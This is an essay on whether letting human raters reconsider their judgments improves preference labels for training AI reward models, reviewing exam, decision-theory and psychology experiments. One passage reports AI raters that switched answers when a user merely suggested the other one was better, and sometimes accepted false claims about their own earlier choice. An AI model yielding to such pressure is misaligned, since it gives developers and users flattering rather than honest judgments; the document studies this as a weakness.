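People who reviewed their estimates one at a time changed them by $65,461 on average, but the estimates did not end up reliably closer to the true prices or to one another. This task is the nearest equivalent to what Tao and colleagues asked people to do, so the result is a reason to doubt that just inviting people to reconsider usually produces gains like theirs.

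Random pairs did no better, although people who reviewed them changed 44% of the estimates they saw again. They saw only some of their 30 flats again. Nothing about the random pairs suggested an error, so they worked much like a placebo prompt. A developer who judged the review system by how many labels it changed would have wrongly thought it a success.

Carefully chosen pairs did help. To choose them, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues had 800 other people compare flats, then trained a model to predict which of two flats most people would consider more expensive. Its predictions matched the true order 88.5% of the time. The software then picked pairs that a participant had ranked opposite to the model's prediction. Participants changed 69% of the estimates they saw in these pairs. The change rates imply that they saw about 17 of the 30 flats, so the gain was about $58,000 per flat reviewed. Telling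 people that most others disagreed with their ranking made no reliable difference, perhaps because the mistake was already obvious once the two flats were side by side.

The predicted price's apparent threefold advantage over the chosen pairs depends on the measure. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also checked how often people's estimates put two flats in the wrong order. The predicted price removed 22% of these errors and the chosen pairs removed 20%. People had tended to guess too low for all flats, and a predicted price probably corrects this more easily than a comparison does. Training a reward model on comparisons requires the correct order, so the two methods are about equally good for this purpose. The chosen pairs also don't require anyone to know the true prices.

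Both methods depend on good information. In a pilot on predicting criminal reoffending, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave people advice that was right only 58% of the time, and it often led them away from correct answers. *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction in Crowdsourced Microtasks* (Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues, 2018) found that letting online workers update their answers after seeing someone else's worked better when the other answers came from better workers. When a question has no right answer, pairs chosen by majority opinion could only make raters more alike.

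### Quick choices revised within seconds

An option often looks more attractive beside a slightly worse version of itself, called a decoy. For example, a rater choosing among three letters to a landlord might favour the fierce one partly because one of the others is the same letter with spelling mistakes.

Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, tested whether this bias persists when people have a few more seconds to think. Participants chose between offers of fuel, each with a quantity and a total price, and the best offer had the lowest price per litre. They had 20 seconds and could switch as often as they liked. The software then picked one of those seconds at random and paid them according to the offer selected at that moment. This rewarded participants for quickly selecting a sensible offer and then looking for a better one.

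The decoy gave the offer it resembled a lead over the main alternative that peaked at about 25 percentage points, after allowing for differences in price. In the first experiment, with 111 participants, the lead had almost vanished by the end of the 20 seconds. In the second, with 198 participants, few of them students, it fell to about a third of its peak. Participants typically made their first click after about five seconds and their second about four seconds later. Most of the decline came from participants revising their choices, and the rest came from slower participants, who were less biased when they did choose.

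In the first experiment, more thought did not reduce the bias when the two main offers were equally good. It helped when people could find a better deal by working out the price per litre, but here neither offer was better. Raters comparing two equally good answers may stay just as susceptible to this kind of bias, even after a second look.

The payment rule also encouraged people to treat their early clicks as provisional, so this experiment is closer to a test of unfinished first judgments than of second looks. It supports letting raters, especially fast ones, change their selection before submitting it, since the participants who chose fastest were also the most likely to switch. It offers little evidence about reopening a judgment days later.

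### Changed exam answers

The largest body of evidence on people reconsidering their own answers comes from exams. About three in four students believe that changing an answer tends to lower their score. In a survey at Texas A&M University, 55% of teaching staff agreed, and only 16% thought that changing answers helps.

The psychologists Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller explain the first-instinct fallacy, the belief that it is better to stick with a first answer, in *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005). In a later account of the research, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues describe checking the exam papers of 1,561 psychology students, which contained 3,291 changed answers. Of the changes, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another, a net gain of about 26 correct answers per 100 changes. If the students had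 answered every question afresh with the same ability, they would have gained none on average. Wirtz and colleagues also reviewed 33 earlier studies, none of which found that changing answers left people worse off.

They trace the mistaken belief to regret. Students lose just as much by sticking with a wrong answer as by abandoning a right one, but they remember abandoning the right one better because it is more annoying to lose a point they had already won. To test this, they showed people a mock quiz show in which a contestant either always kept a first answer or always switched. Both strategies produced the same number of right and wrong answers, but viewers remembered sticking as more successful. Raters may have the same bias. If so, they may not revise their labels even when given a way to reopen them.

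More recent research finds smaller benefits. *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, 2019) studied 27,830 people taking a US medical licensing exam. In a one-hour block of 40 to 45 questions, the average candidate returned to 16 questions and changed 1.4 answers. Per candidate, 0.59 answers went from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong, a net gain of about one correct answer for every five candidates. These figures exclude corrections made before moving on to another question, so misclicks contribute little. Stronger candidates made 1.58 corrections for every new mistake, compared with 1.28 for candidates who failed.

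Kim (2019) points out in *Partial Identification of Answer Reviewing Effects in Multiple-Choice Exams* that students choose which answers to revisit, and nobody knows what would have happened if they had revisited the others. A favourable ratio of corrections to new mistakes therefore does not show that everyone should review every answer. Kim analysed the mathematics tests of 71,902 fourth-grade pupils. On 52 of the 53 questions, more pupils switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong. On the remaining question, 595 pupils corrected a mistake and 1,238 changed a right answer to a wrong one.

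Such results show only that reviewing helped the pupils who chose to do it. To generalize to everyone, Kim has to assume that the pupils who left an answer alone would have corrected more mistakes than they introduced. This is plausible, but answer sheets can't confirm it. The exam research is therefore a better argument for letting raters reopen a judgment they doubt than for having them review every comparison.

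Raters can also record their doubts as they make each judgment. In *The instinct fallacy*, Feather, Zmuda and colleagues (2015) had students note their confidence in each answer during a real exam. Both revised answers and answers that students had considered changing but kept were right more often than wrong. The confidence ratings predicted which choice was better in each case, while impressions formed after the exam predicted performance poorly. A developer could ask raters for a similar rating with each comparison and reopen the least confident ones first.

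### How much each kind of second look helped

These results are easier to compare as the net number of right answers gained per 100 judgments. For the flats, a judgment is how someone's estimates ranked two flats.

| Second look | Net gain per 100 | Control |
|---|---|---|
| AI models reconsider mathematics answers | −1.4 to +0.5 | Answering afresh did about as well or better |
| People review flats one at a time or in random pairs | About 0 | These are the controls for the other flat reviews |
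| Medical candidates reopen answers of their choice | 1.2 | None |
| People reconsider mathematics answers | 5.0 | None |
| People review pairs of flats chosen for disagreement | 5.0 to 5.1 | Random pairs |
| People review flats with a predicted price | 5.2 | The same review without the prediction |
| AI models learn whether a mathematics answer is right | 1.1 to 7.4 | Reflection without that information |

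The clearest gains came when the second look gave people useful information, such as a predicted price, a sign of what others thought, or notice that an answer was wrong. A rater who starts at 80% accuracy makes 20 mistakes per 100 answers, so five more right answers would remove a quarter of them. The medical candidates' gain looks small partly because they kept 91% of the answers they reopened. They gained about 14 right answers for every 100 they changed.

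## When there is no right answer, do people stand by their revisions?

Nothing like an exam's answer key or a flat's asking price can settle whether a fierce letter is better than a polite one. Economists have the same difficulty with gambles. If someone prefers a guaranteed $10 to a 50% chance of $25, nobody else can show that the preference is wrong. Yet the statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error when he reversed one of his own preferences.

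Economists have turned Savage's idea into a test that doesn't require anyone else to know which choice was right. They find conflicting choices by the same person, show them together, and let the person change any or none of them. If the person changes a choice to remove the conflict, the economists treat the original choice as a mistake, but if the person sees the conflict and keeps it, they treat it as a preference.

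### A rater who goes round in a circle

Suppose the rater of the two letters to the landlord also sees letter C, which mostly quotes tenancy law. The rater prefers the fierce letter A to the polite letter B because A sets a deadline, B to C because B is easier to read, and C to A because C makes no empty threats. These choices form a cycle, which breaks the rule of transitivity that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

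A reward model cannot reproduce a cycle in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, because it gives each answer a single score. If it were trained on only these three labels, the best fit under the Bradley-Terry formula would give all three answers equal scores, even though the rater had a reason for every choice.

A rater who is shown the cycle might decide that choosing C over A was hasty and switch that label, which gives the developer a ranking to train on. Or the rater might stand by all three choices because each letter is better than the next in a different way, and then no single score can describe what the rater thinks. The rater might also leave the cycle alone just to get on with the next task, and the developer could easily mistake that for conviction.

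### People choose rules, then break them

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 people, mainly undergraduates, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. If someone selected a rule, the software applied it for them. For example, if they selected transitivity, then chose gamble A over B and B over C, the software would pick A over C. People who declined the rule made that last choice themselves. Selecting a rule could affect how much real money a participant received.

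The list also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". About 85% of people selected the rules and about 10% selected their opposites, so they were not just agreeing to everything.

Participants then made 33 choices between gambles. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked many of these choices because they had led people to break the rules in earlier research. Selecting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, the software showed participants each violation beside the rule they had selected, and they could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

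| Rule | Violations | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Same pair, same choice | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| The best of three options also wins when one of the others is gone | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Swapping a part that both gambles share changes nothing | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
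| A gamble with better chances of winning more is better | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

The remaining few percent changed something but stayed inconsistent, or changed the choice and dropped the rule as well.

The overall figure of 47% is low mainly because the last two rules account for 62% of the violations. Both involve mixing gambles, and people may not have understood why their choices broke these rules. On the three simplest rules, people usually changed their choices. The "same pair, same choice" rule is the closest to a rater's ordinary inconsistency. When people saw that they had answered the same question in two different ways, they made their answers consistent 79% of the time.

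Some people who left a conflict in place were probably tired. People left conflicts in place 31% of the time at their first opportunity to revise a violation of a given rule and 40% of the time at their last, though that difference could be chance. In another version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves, they selected more rules and so had more conflicts to review. The share they left alone rose from 33% to 65%. If a developer shows raters many conflicts in a row, they may give the later ones little thought.

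### Conflicts and placebo prompts

Nielsen and Rehbeck used no placebo prompts, because they expected the extra screens to tire people. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) did use them in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments and presented the same investments in several forms. For example, one screen might show a gamble in two stages and another only the overall odds. The figures below are for the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later.

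When a student had chosen differently in two forms, the software displayed both answers and asked whether the situations differed enough to justify different choices. The student could keep both answers or switch one or both. About half of these prompts were placebos showing two answers that already agreed. Students made their answers agree in 46.0% of the conflicting cases, but made them disagree in only 1.9% of the placebo cases.

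People do not always keep so many of their answers unchanged. In the experiment on flat prices, participants who reviewed random pairs changed 44% of the estimates they saw again. It is easy to adjust a dollar estimate slightly, whereas Benjamin and colleagues asked only whether two choices should match. A developer would therefore need to measure the placebo rate for its own task and screen.

The 1.9% doesn't rule out that students revised because they thought the researchers wanted matching answers. Such students would also have fixed the conflicts and left the placebos alone, as most students did when they revised. But students' initial choices in the two sessions agreed 68.1% of the time, and their final choices agreed 72.2% of the time. If they had settled each conflict at random, there would be no reason to expect an increase. They seem to have been moving towards preferences they still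 held weeks later, although a gain of four points is small.

Students also explained their revisions, saying that the first choice was a mistake in 45.7% of cases and that answering the questions had changed what they wanted in 38.4%. The second reason fits the idea that people construct preferences as they answer. If they do, a revision can be sincere even if the student didn't have that preference before.

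### Cycles disappear and come back

Over the two sessions, conflicts between forms fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues handled cycles differently from conflicts. They told students that the software could not work out how to rank their options, and asked them to number the options in order or tick a box to refuse. Students ranked the options for 72.9% of the cycles. Even a careless ranking removes a cycle, and there was no placebo version of this screen, so the fall in cycles is weaker evidence of reflection than the fall in conflicts.

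When students refused to rank the options, they most often said they didn't know which they preferred (45.6%). They said the options seemed equally good in only 15.0% of refusals. Before making any choices, more than half of the students said they could imagine having preferences that form a cycle, preferring one prize to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

Many of the cycles came back between sessions. Students could produce up to three cycles, and averaged 1.1 at the start of the first session and 0.1 at the end. At the start of the second session the average was back up to 0.8, then fell to 0.2. Most students saw different sums of money the second time, so they could not repeat their corrected answers. If raters behave similarly, showing them their cycles will change the labels they review but will do little to prevent cycles in their next batch.

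Students broke one rule about as often at the end (14.2% of possible cases) as at the start (13.9%). Under this rule, a later investment decision should not depend on whether the person also made the earlier decision that led to it. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that students were comparing their prospects with a safe option they had turned down. That should have made them bolder, but about as many became more cautious as became bolder. The violations may still reflect real preferences that differ from student to student.

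### Which violations do people regard as mistakes?

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-analysed the data from Nielsen and Rehbeck's 110 participants one rule at a time. They asked whether people changed their choices more readily to fit a sensible rule than to fit its absurd opposite. The difference was reliable for only two rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives (the rule about the best of three options). Bayle and colleagues conclude that people see only violations of these two rules as mistakes.

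That conclusion is too strong for the "same pair, same choice" rule. Few people had selected its opposite, so there were only seven violations of the opposite to compare with, and Bayle and colleagues call for a larger sample. The evidence is better on the rule about mixing both gambles with a third, which Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested on 500 people online. In that test, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of violations and to fit its opposite in 31% as well.

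Bayle and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 451 people online, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. People who had selected and broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for its opposite. The laboratory figures by the same measure were 71% and 17%, so this confirms the original result in a weaker form. Of the online participants, 51% also selected the absurd opposite, which suggests that many were confused or not paying attention. Remote raters may be more like these participants than like students in a supervised laboratory.

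Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Nielsen and Rehbeck. They dropped the absurd rules, which might have made the sensible ones look better by contrast, and used gambles that people might have a reason to choose inconsistently. In this example, one random draw decides what all three gambles pay:

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
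|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing out may choose Y over X, because X could pay €5 when Y would have paid €14. The same person may choose Z over Y to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and X over Z to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. These choices form a cycle, but the person has the same sensible motive each time. In a 1991 experiment with smaller sums, 21 of 100 people made this cycle of choices.

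Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the rule, and as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule. Among the 237 students in the main experiment, about 70% of the violations that fitted either description were intentional. For violations of transitivity, the share was 73%.

The two experiments' results differ partly because they count different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed the rule beforehand. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction, the intentional share for transitivity fell from 73% to 43%. A developer who showed cycles to every rater would include those who never accepted the rule, so 73% may be the better guide.

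But "intentional" may be too strong for some of these violations. In about 71% of the intentional cases, the student had rejected the rule at the start and did not change that decision. This could reflect a firm view, but changing nothing was also the easiest option. In another version, 112 students answered some questions twice in identical form, and 71% of the clear-cut violations of "same pair, same choice" still counted as intentional. Few people can have a considered reason for answering the same question in two ways. More likely, they found the gambles about equally good and saw no need to choose the same one each time.

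Asking people how confident they feel would not reliably separate these cases from mistakes. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people. Low confidence in a choice between gambles often meant that the options were nearly tied or that the person wasn't sure the gamble would pay off, rather than that they thought they could have chosen better. Confidence ratings predicted which exam answers were right, but they may be a poorer guide when a question has no right answer.

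### Pressure to please the experimenter

People may also revise a choice because they think the researcher wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to limit this by using neutral wording and by confronting people only with rules they themselves had chosen. The absurd rules give a rough measure of the pressure that remained. When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a sensible rule, 79% of the time they changed their choices rather than drop the rule. With an absurd rule, they still did so 36% of the time.

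Herweg and colleagues argue that other features of the design also favoured the rules. The screens called them "rules" and told people that their choices were inconsistent with them. Each violation was also shown separately, so nobody saw a repeated pattern that might have looked like a preference. In their own study, Herweg and colleagues used the term "choice assistant" instead, and had people review all their choices under a rule together, including those that already fitted it.

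Some people may defer to a rule because they find the rule hard to assess. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, people who scored below average on a reasoning test were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule (36% versus 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people use a rule to settle choices they find difficult. One participant reported switching exactly the choices that had been hardest to make.

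Researchers can avoid promoting a rule by not mentioning one. In *Pre-Analysis Plan for Risky Mistakes and Revisions*, Breig and Feldman (2019) define a mistake as a choice that the person would later revise if given the chance. They had 33 people set a slider to trade the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, then revisit some of their choices. The screen showed the earlier choice in only some cases, and showing it lowered the chance of a revision by about 24 percentage points.

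Without the reminder, people were in effect answering again from scratch. Few people can put a slider in exactly the same place twice, so some of those revisions must have been noise. With the reminder, some people may have kept their old answer to save effort. The same rater could therefore seem unreliable in blind re-rating and steady in prompted revision, even if they thought equally hard in both.

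### Cycles among AI answers

None of these experiments used AI answers, but transitivity applies directly to such answers. It requires no understanding of probability, and it makes as much sense for letters as for gambles. To find a cycle, a developer needs a rater to judge all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt, so a dataset with only two answers per prompt cannot contain one.

Some cycles will appear even if a rater has a perfectly orderly ranking. Suppose the rater usually ranks the letters A, B, C but departs from that ranking on 20% of comparisons, the rate implied by the 68% test-retest agreement for AI answers. A cycle appears if the rater slips only on A against C, or slips on both of the other pairs but not on that one:

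0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

Noise alone would therefore produce a cycle in about one in six sets of three. If the rater had no preference and chose at random, the rate would be one in four.

Removing such a cycle improves the labels only if the rater changes the right one. On average, 1.8 of the three labels in the cycle match the rater's usual view. Correcting a wrong label raises this to 2.8, but switching one of the three at random lowers it to 1.6. Transitivity doesn't show which label to change, because switching any of the three removes the cycle, so the rater has to read the letters again. A screen that requires a ranking will produce consistent labels even if the rater doesn't reread the letters. If the letters really are tied, it will replace a fair record of the tie with an arbitrary order.

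Independence of irrelevant alternatives matters when raters choose the best of several answers. If a rater picks the fierce letter from a set of three but prefers the polite one when the third is removed, the third may have been a decoy. Developers could show the rater both choices. The rules about mixing gambles have no obvious equivalent in ordinary comparisons of answers.

Conflicts between judgments on different prompts, such as those about the landlord and the garage, are harder to interpret. When the students in the retirement experiment left two choices in conflict, they explained in 56.8% of cases that the situations were different enough to justify it. Raters can often say the same about two prompts, so a developer who treats every such conflict as an error would be asking them to give up distinctions they meant to make.

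We should not assume the same percentages apply to AI training. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose their gambles to provoke violations, and Benjamin and colleagues asked students about a retirement more than 40 years away, when no money depended on their answers. Raters compare long texts that can differ in accuracy, tone and completeness at once. They therefore have more chances to judge each pair by a different standard, as the rater of the three letters did, and may produce more cycles that they would defend.

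## When does reflection make judgments worse?

The economists' test relies on people knowing what they chose and why, and psychologists have found that people can be wrong about both. A rater who reconsiders may defend an answer they never picked, or change their preferences to fit an earlier choice. Careful thought can also leave the original bias unchanged.

### Defending the rejected answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave 50 online workers an ordinary rating task of 20 comparisons each. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed raters the answer they had chosen and asked why it was better. On four of those ten pages, the software secretly showed the rejected answer instead and labeled it as the rater's selection. Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, or at least unmentioned.

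In one comparison, the prompt asked why people call Lucifer the morning star. The rater chose an answer about the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer itself as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The rater praised this second answer for giving "specific and accurate information".

The 91% overstates how often people defended the wrong answer. Only 42 of the 200 explanations (21%) clearly drew on the swapped answer. Another 69 (34.5%) fitted the answer the rater had chosen, so these raters probably wrote from memory without rereading the page closely. Another 71 (35.5%) were vague, such as "Good response. I like it", and could have been about either answer. AI models did most of this sorting, so the shares may be a little off.

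Eleven raters reported at least one swap during the task, but nine others didn't mention the trick until a questionnaire at the end. Wu argues that unspoken suspicion makes no difference to training, because labelling software stores only the rater's choices. The swap came after the choice, so a developer would still have the real choice on file. The raters' silence would do harm only if the developer treated their explanation, or the lack of an objection, as confirmation of whatever the page displayed.

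The page made swaps hard to catch because it showed a single answer with nothing to compare it to. Many raters probably also had weak preferences, since their choices matched the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time. But people miss swaps even between very different options. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010) secretly swapped the jams and teas that people had chosen. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

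A swap can change what people prefer afterwards. In an experiment by Johansson (2013) on choices between faces, people who had been given the wrong face chose it more often when the same pair came up again, and rated it as more attractive. A rater who sees a wrong record of an earlier judgment may therefore come to agree with it. As an example of wrong records, Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Fixing the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. A revision screen that shows both answers and marks the earlier choice would give raters a chance to spot such an error.

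AI raters have a related weakness. When Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, nine of them accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. In another test, Wu reported each model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. Newer models may be less easily swayed, but a developer who asks an AI rater to think again should avoid hinting at which answer to prefer.

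### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Asking raters for reasons may make them think harder, but it could also lead them to false beliefs about what they are judging. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. When asked why, nobody mentioned position. *Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical analysis of such cases, suggests that some people hear "why?" as a request for a justification. While looking for one, they may come to believe something false, such as that the pair they chose was the brightest.

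In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) tested whether giving reasons also changes the preference itself. They had 49 students taste strawberry jams and compared the students' preferences with experts' ratings. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each of five jams, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The rankings of students who analyzed the jams had a correlation of only 0.11 with the experts' rankings, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

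In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which then determine the choice. Rating many attributes, they suggest, can make all the options look similar, because each has some good points and some bad ones.

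A rater comparing the two letters to the landlord could make either mistake. A rater who has to give a reason may favour the fierce letter because noting its clear deadline is easier than explaining why the polite letter's tone might keep the landlord cooperative. A form that asks for separate scores on accuracy, tone, length and clarity could instead make the letters look tied.

One objection to the jam experiment is that a student who likes a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake in any ordinary sense. In AI training, agreement with experts is a sensible standard for whether legal advice is correct, but a poor one for how warm a letter should sound. In a later paper, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that people who think about reasons might form better-informed and less impulsive attitudes. They still expect harm in some cases, because they assume that people often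 form satisfactory preferences when left alone.

The MIT Press Reader article also points out that most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have relied on memory. Five students in an early version explained each jam right after tasting it, and their rankings were closer to the experts', but five people are far too few to support a firm conclusion. Students who had written down reasons may also have chosen ratings to match, in case the researchers checked for consistency.

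The broader idea that people decide better without conscious thought has not held up well. In one early experiment, 60% of people chose the best of four imaginary cars after a distracting puzzle, against 25% after deliberate thought. But the people who deliberated had to remember the cars' details. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, distraction gave no advantage, and about 60% chose the best option however they decided. So there is little reason to stop raters from thinking, but there is good reason to keep both answers on the screen so that they don't have to rely on memory.

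More recent experiments show that thinking about reasons can change a judgment without making it clearly better or worse. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people judged moral dilemmas with or without thinking about their reasons. Thinking about reasons had no visible effect on how often they accepted harm for a greater good. But a statistical model that separated the influences on their answers showed that people who thought about reasons gave more weight to moral norms. The result held in three experiments, two of them preregistered (the researchers committed to their analysis in advance). A developer who asks raters for reasons when they judge ethically sensitive answers may therefore get labels that follow moral norms more closely.

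It also matters when raters are asked for their reasons. In the PrivacyAlign study, raters wrote their explanations too late to affect their first judgments, but had them in mind when they could revise. Wu suggests that raters state their criteria before they choose. This might stop them from inventing reasons to fit whatever is on the screen, but it resembles what the jam tasters did before their ratings moved away from the experts'. It is probably safer for the developer to supply the criteria, for example by asking raters whether the legal deadline is real.

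An explanation for one judgment can also lead people to change others. Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, gave 60 people sets of statements that conflicted with a new fact, along with an explanation of the conflict. In the simplest problems, changing one statement would have been enough, but people changed an average of 2.14. In a more complicated type of problem that also needed only one change, they changed an average of 2.87. Some of these extra changes were reasonable. If someone learns that people with good coping strategies can concentrate while worried, they should doubt every statement that assumes otherwise. But a rater who resolves one conflict by deciding that polite letters work better might also change labels that were right, such as one for a tenant who had already sent three polite letters.

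### Bending a preference to fit an earlier choice

*A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) explains how an earlier choice can distort a later one. In its main example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away. A snowstorm hits on the day of the game. Bob would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free, but he goes because he paid for it.

The theory assumes that Bob cares about what he really gains and about being able to justify what he has done. He may adopt any preferences he finds believable, and he chooses them together with his action to maximise:

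(1 − γ) × real value + γ × (value under the adopted preferences − best value he could have had under those preferences)

The second bracket is zero if his adopted preferences make everything he did look right, and negative otherwise. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about justification. Suppose the game is really worth 180 to him and driving through the storm is worth −200. If he stays at home, he has lost 100 and has to admit that he should not have bought the ticket, so the total is −100 whatever γ is. If he goes, the real value is 180 − 200 − 100 = −120. But if he convinces himself that he loves basketball enough to value the game at 300, buying the ticket looks right and the second bracket is zero. The total is then −120 × (1 − γ), which is better than −100 if γ is more than one sixth.

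Bob can justify using the ticket only because it is believable that he loves basketball. Eyster and colleagues replace the ticket with a $100 financial contract that he can use or let expire. Using it in a snowstorm would cost him another $20. No believable preference makes losing $120 better than losing $100, so he lets it expire. By the same reasoning, a rater should find it much easier to justify a past judgment about an AI answer's tone than to justify having accepted a wrong sum.

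The theory also covers someone who faces the same problem twice and learns something in between. If the first choice turns out to have been a mistake, it predicts that the second will be biased towards the first. Suppose a rater picks the fierce letter and then learns that its deadline has no legal basis. The rater can justify the first judgment by deciding that firmness matters more than legal accuracy. A rater who knew this about the deadline from the start would have no earlier judgment to justify.

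*Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) reports an experiment in which some people wrote down an estimate before receiving helpful information they didn't know was coming. They could then revise the estimate freely. Others received the information before making any estimate. The final estimates of those who had estimated first were further from the helpful information, and they earned less money. *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018) also found that writing down a first estimate made final beliefs substantially less accurate, and attributed this to an internal desire to be consistent.

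In studies like PrivacyAlign, having raters commit to a view before they see the AI's list protects them from deferring to it, but may also make them too slow to accept its correct points.

People also try to look consistent to others. In another experiment by Falk and Zimmermann, some participants saw two people's earlier estimates and chose one of the two to do another estimation task. They tended to choose the more consistent person, and estimators who knew that someone would make this choice gave more consistent estimates. Raters whose pay or future work depends on their test-retest agreement have a similar reason to repeat an answer they no longer believe.

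Evidence is mixed on whether people are more likely to continue with an investment because they have already spent money on it. Eyster and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Martens and Orzen in which past costs affected later investment much more when people had made the first investment themselves. But Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found that when real money was at stake, people who had invested more were less likely to continue. They did find the usual bias in imaginary scenarios. Rating is perhaps closer to those scenarios, because raters rarely lose anything by standing by a bad label. Stalinski warns that many studies in this field are too small to rule out the effect.

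There is better evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that this could happen even if nobody's tastes changed. Ratings are noisy, so people often slightly prefer one of two items they rated equally. They tend to choose the one they already liked better, and the second ratings may reflect that existing preference.

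*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that dealt with this problem. Across 2,191 people, choosing still shifted later preferences by an average of 0.40 standard deviations.

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) found no such effect. They randomly paired each of eight gambles with a clearly worse or clearly better alternative, so that people had an obvious reason to choose or reject it. People then chose between the same gamble and a new one, for real money. On average, they picked 6.05 of the eight gambles if they had chosen them earlier and 6.02 if they had rejected them. With 586 people in the analysis, the experiment would probably have detected even a fairly small effect.

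These results need not conflict, because nobody has to justify choosing an obviously better gamble. Alós-Ferrer and Granic note that most earlier research involved choices where each option had some advantage over the other. Raters face many comparisons like that, so the 43 studies are probably the better guide to their behaviour, although holiday destinations and faces are still very different from AI answers.

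If people justify a choice because they remember making it, hiding the choice should help. *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* links the effect to remembering the choice. In a group of 24 people who saw reminders of their earlier choices between holiday destinations, the gap between their ratings of chosen and rejected destinations grew by more than the statistical problem could explain. Blind re-rating removes the reminder, but raters can still remember a comparison they judged ten minutes earlier.

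### Bias that survives careful thought

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that professional philosophers' judgments depended on how problems were presented, even though philosophers might seem well equipped to reflect on their own judgments. They judged versions of the trolley problem, which asks when it is acceptable to kill one person to save several, differently depending on which version they saw first (an order effect). Their choice between public health programmes also depended on whether the same outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths.

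The philosophers were no less biased than academics from other fields. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions and descriptions of the case, but this did not reduce order effects or framing effects. *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, an earlier draft, reports that even expertise on the specific issues did not seem to help. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the order effects.

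The result doesn't show that reflection never reduces order effects. Many philosophers had presumably considered these famous cases before, so a short wait may have added little. The instruction also left people to imagine another version of the problem for themselves. In the fuel experiment by Gaudeul and Crosetto, a few more seconds did weaken a decoy's influence, but people there could calculate the price per litre, whereas philosophers have no similar way to calculate how much an order effect has influenced a judgment.

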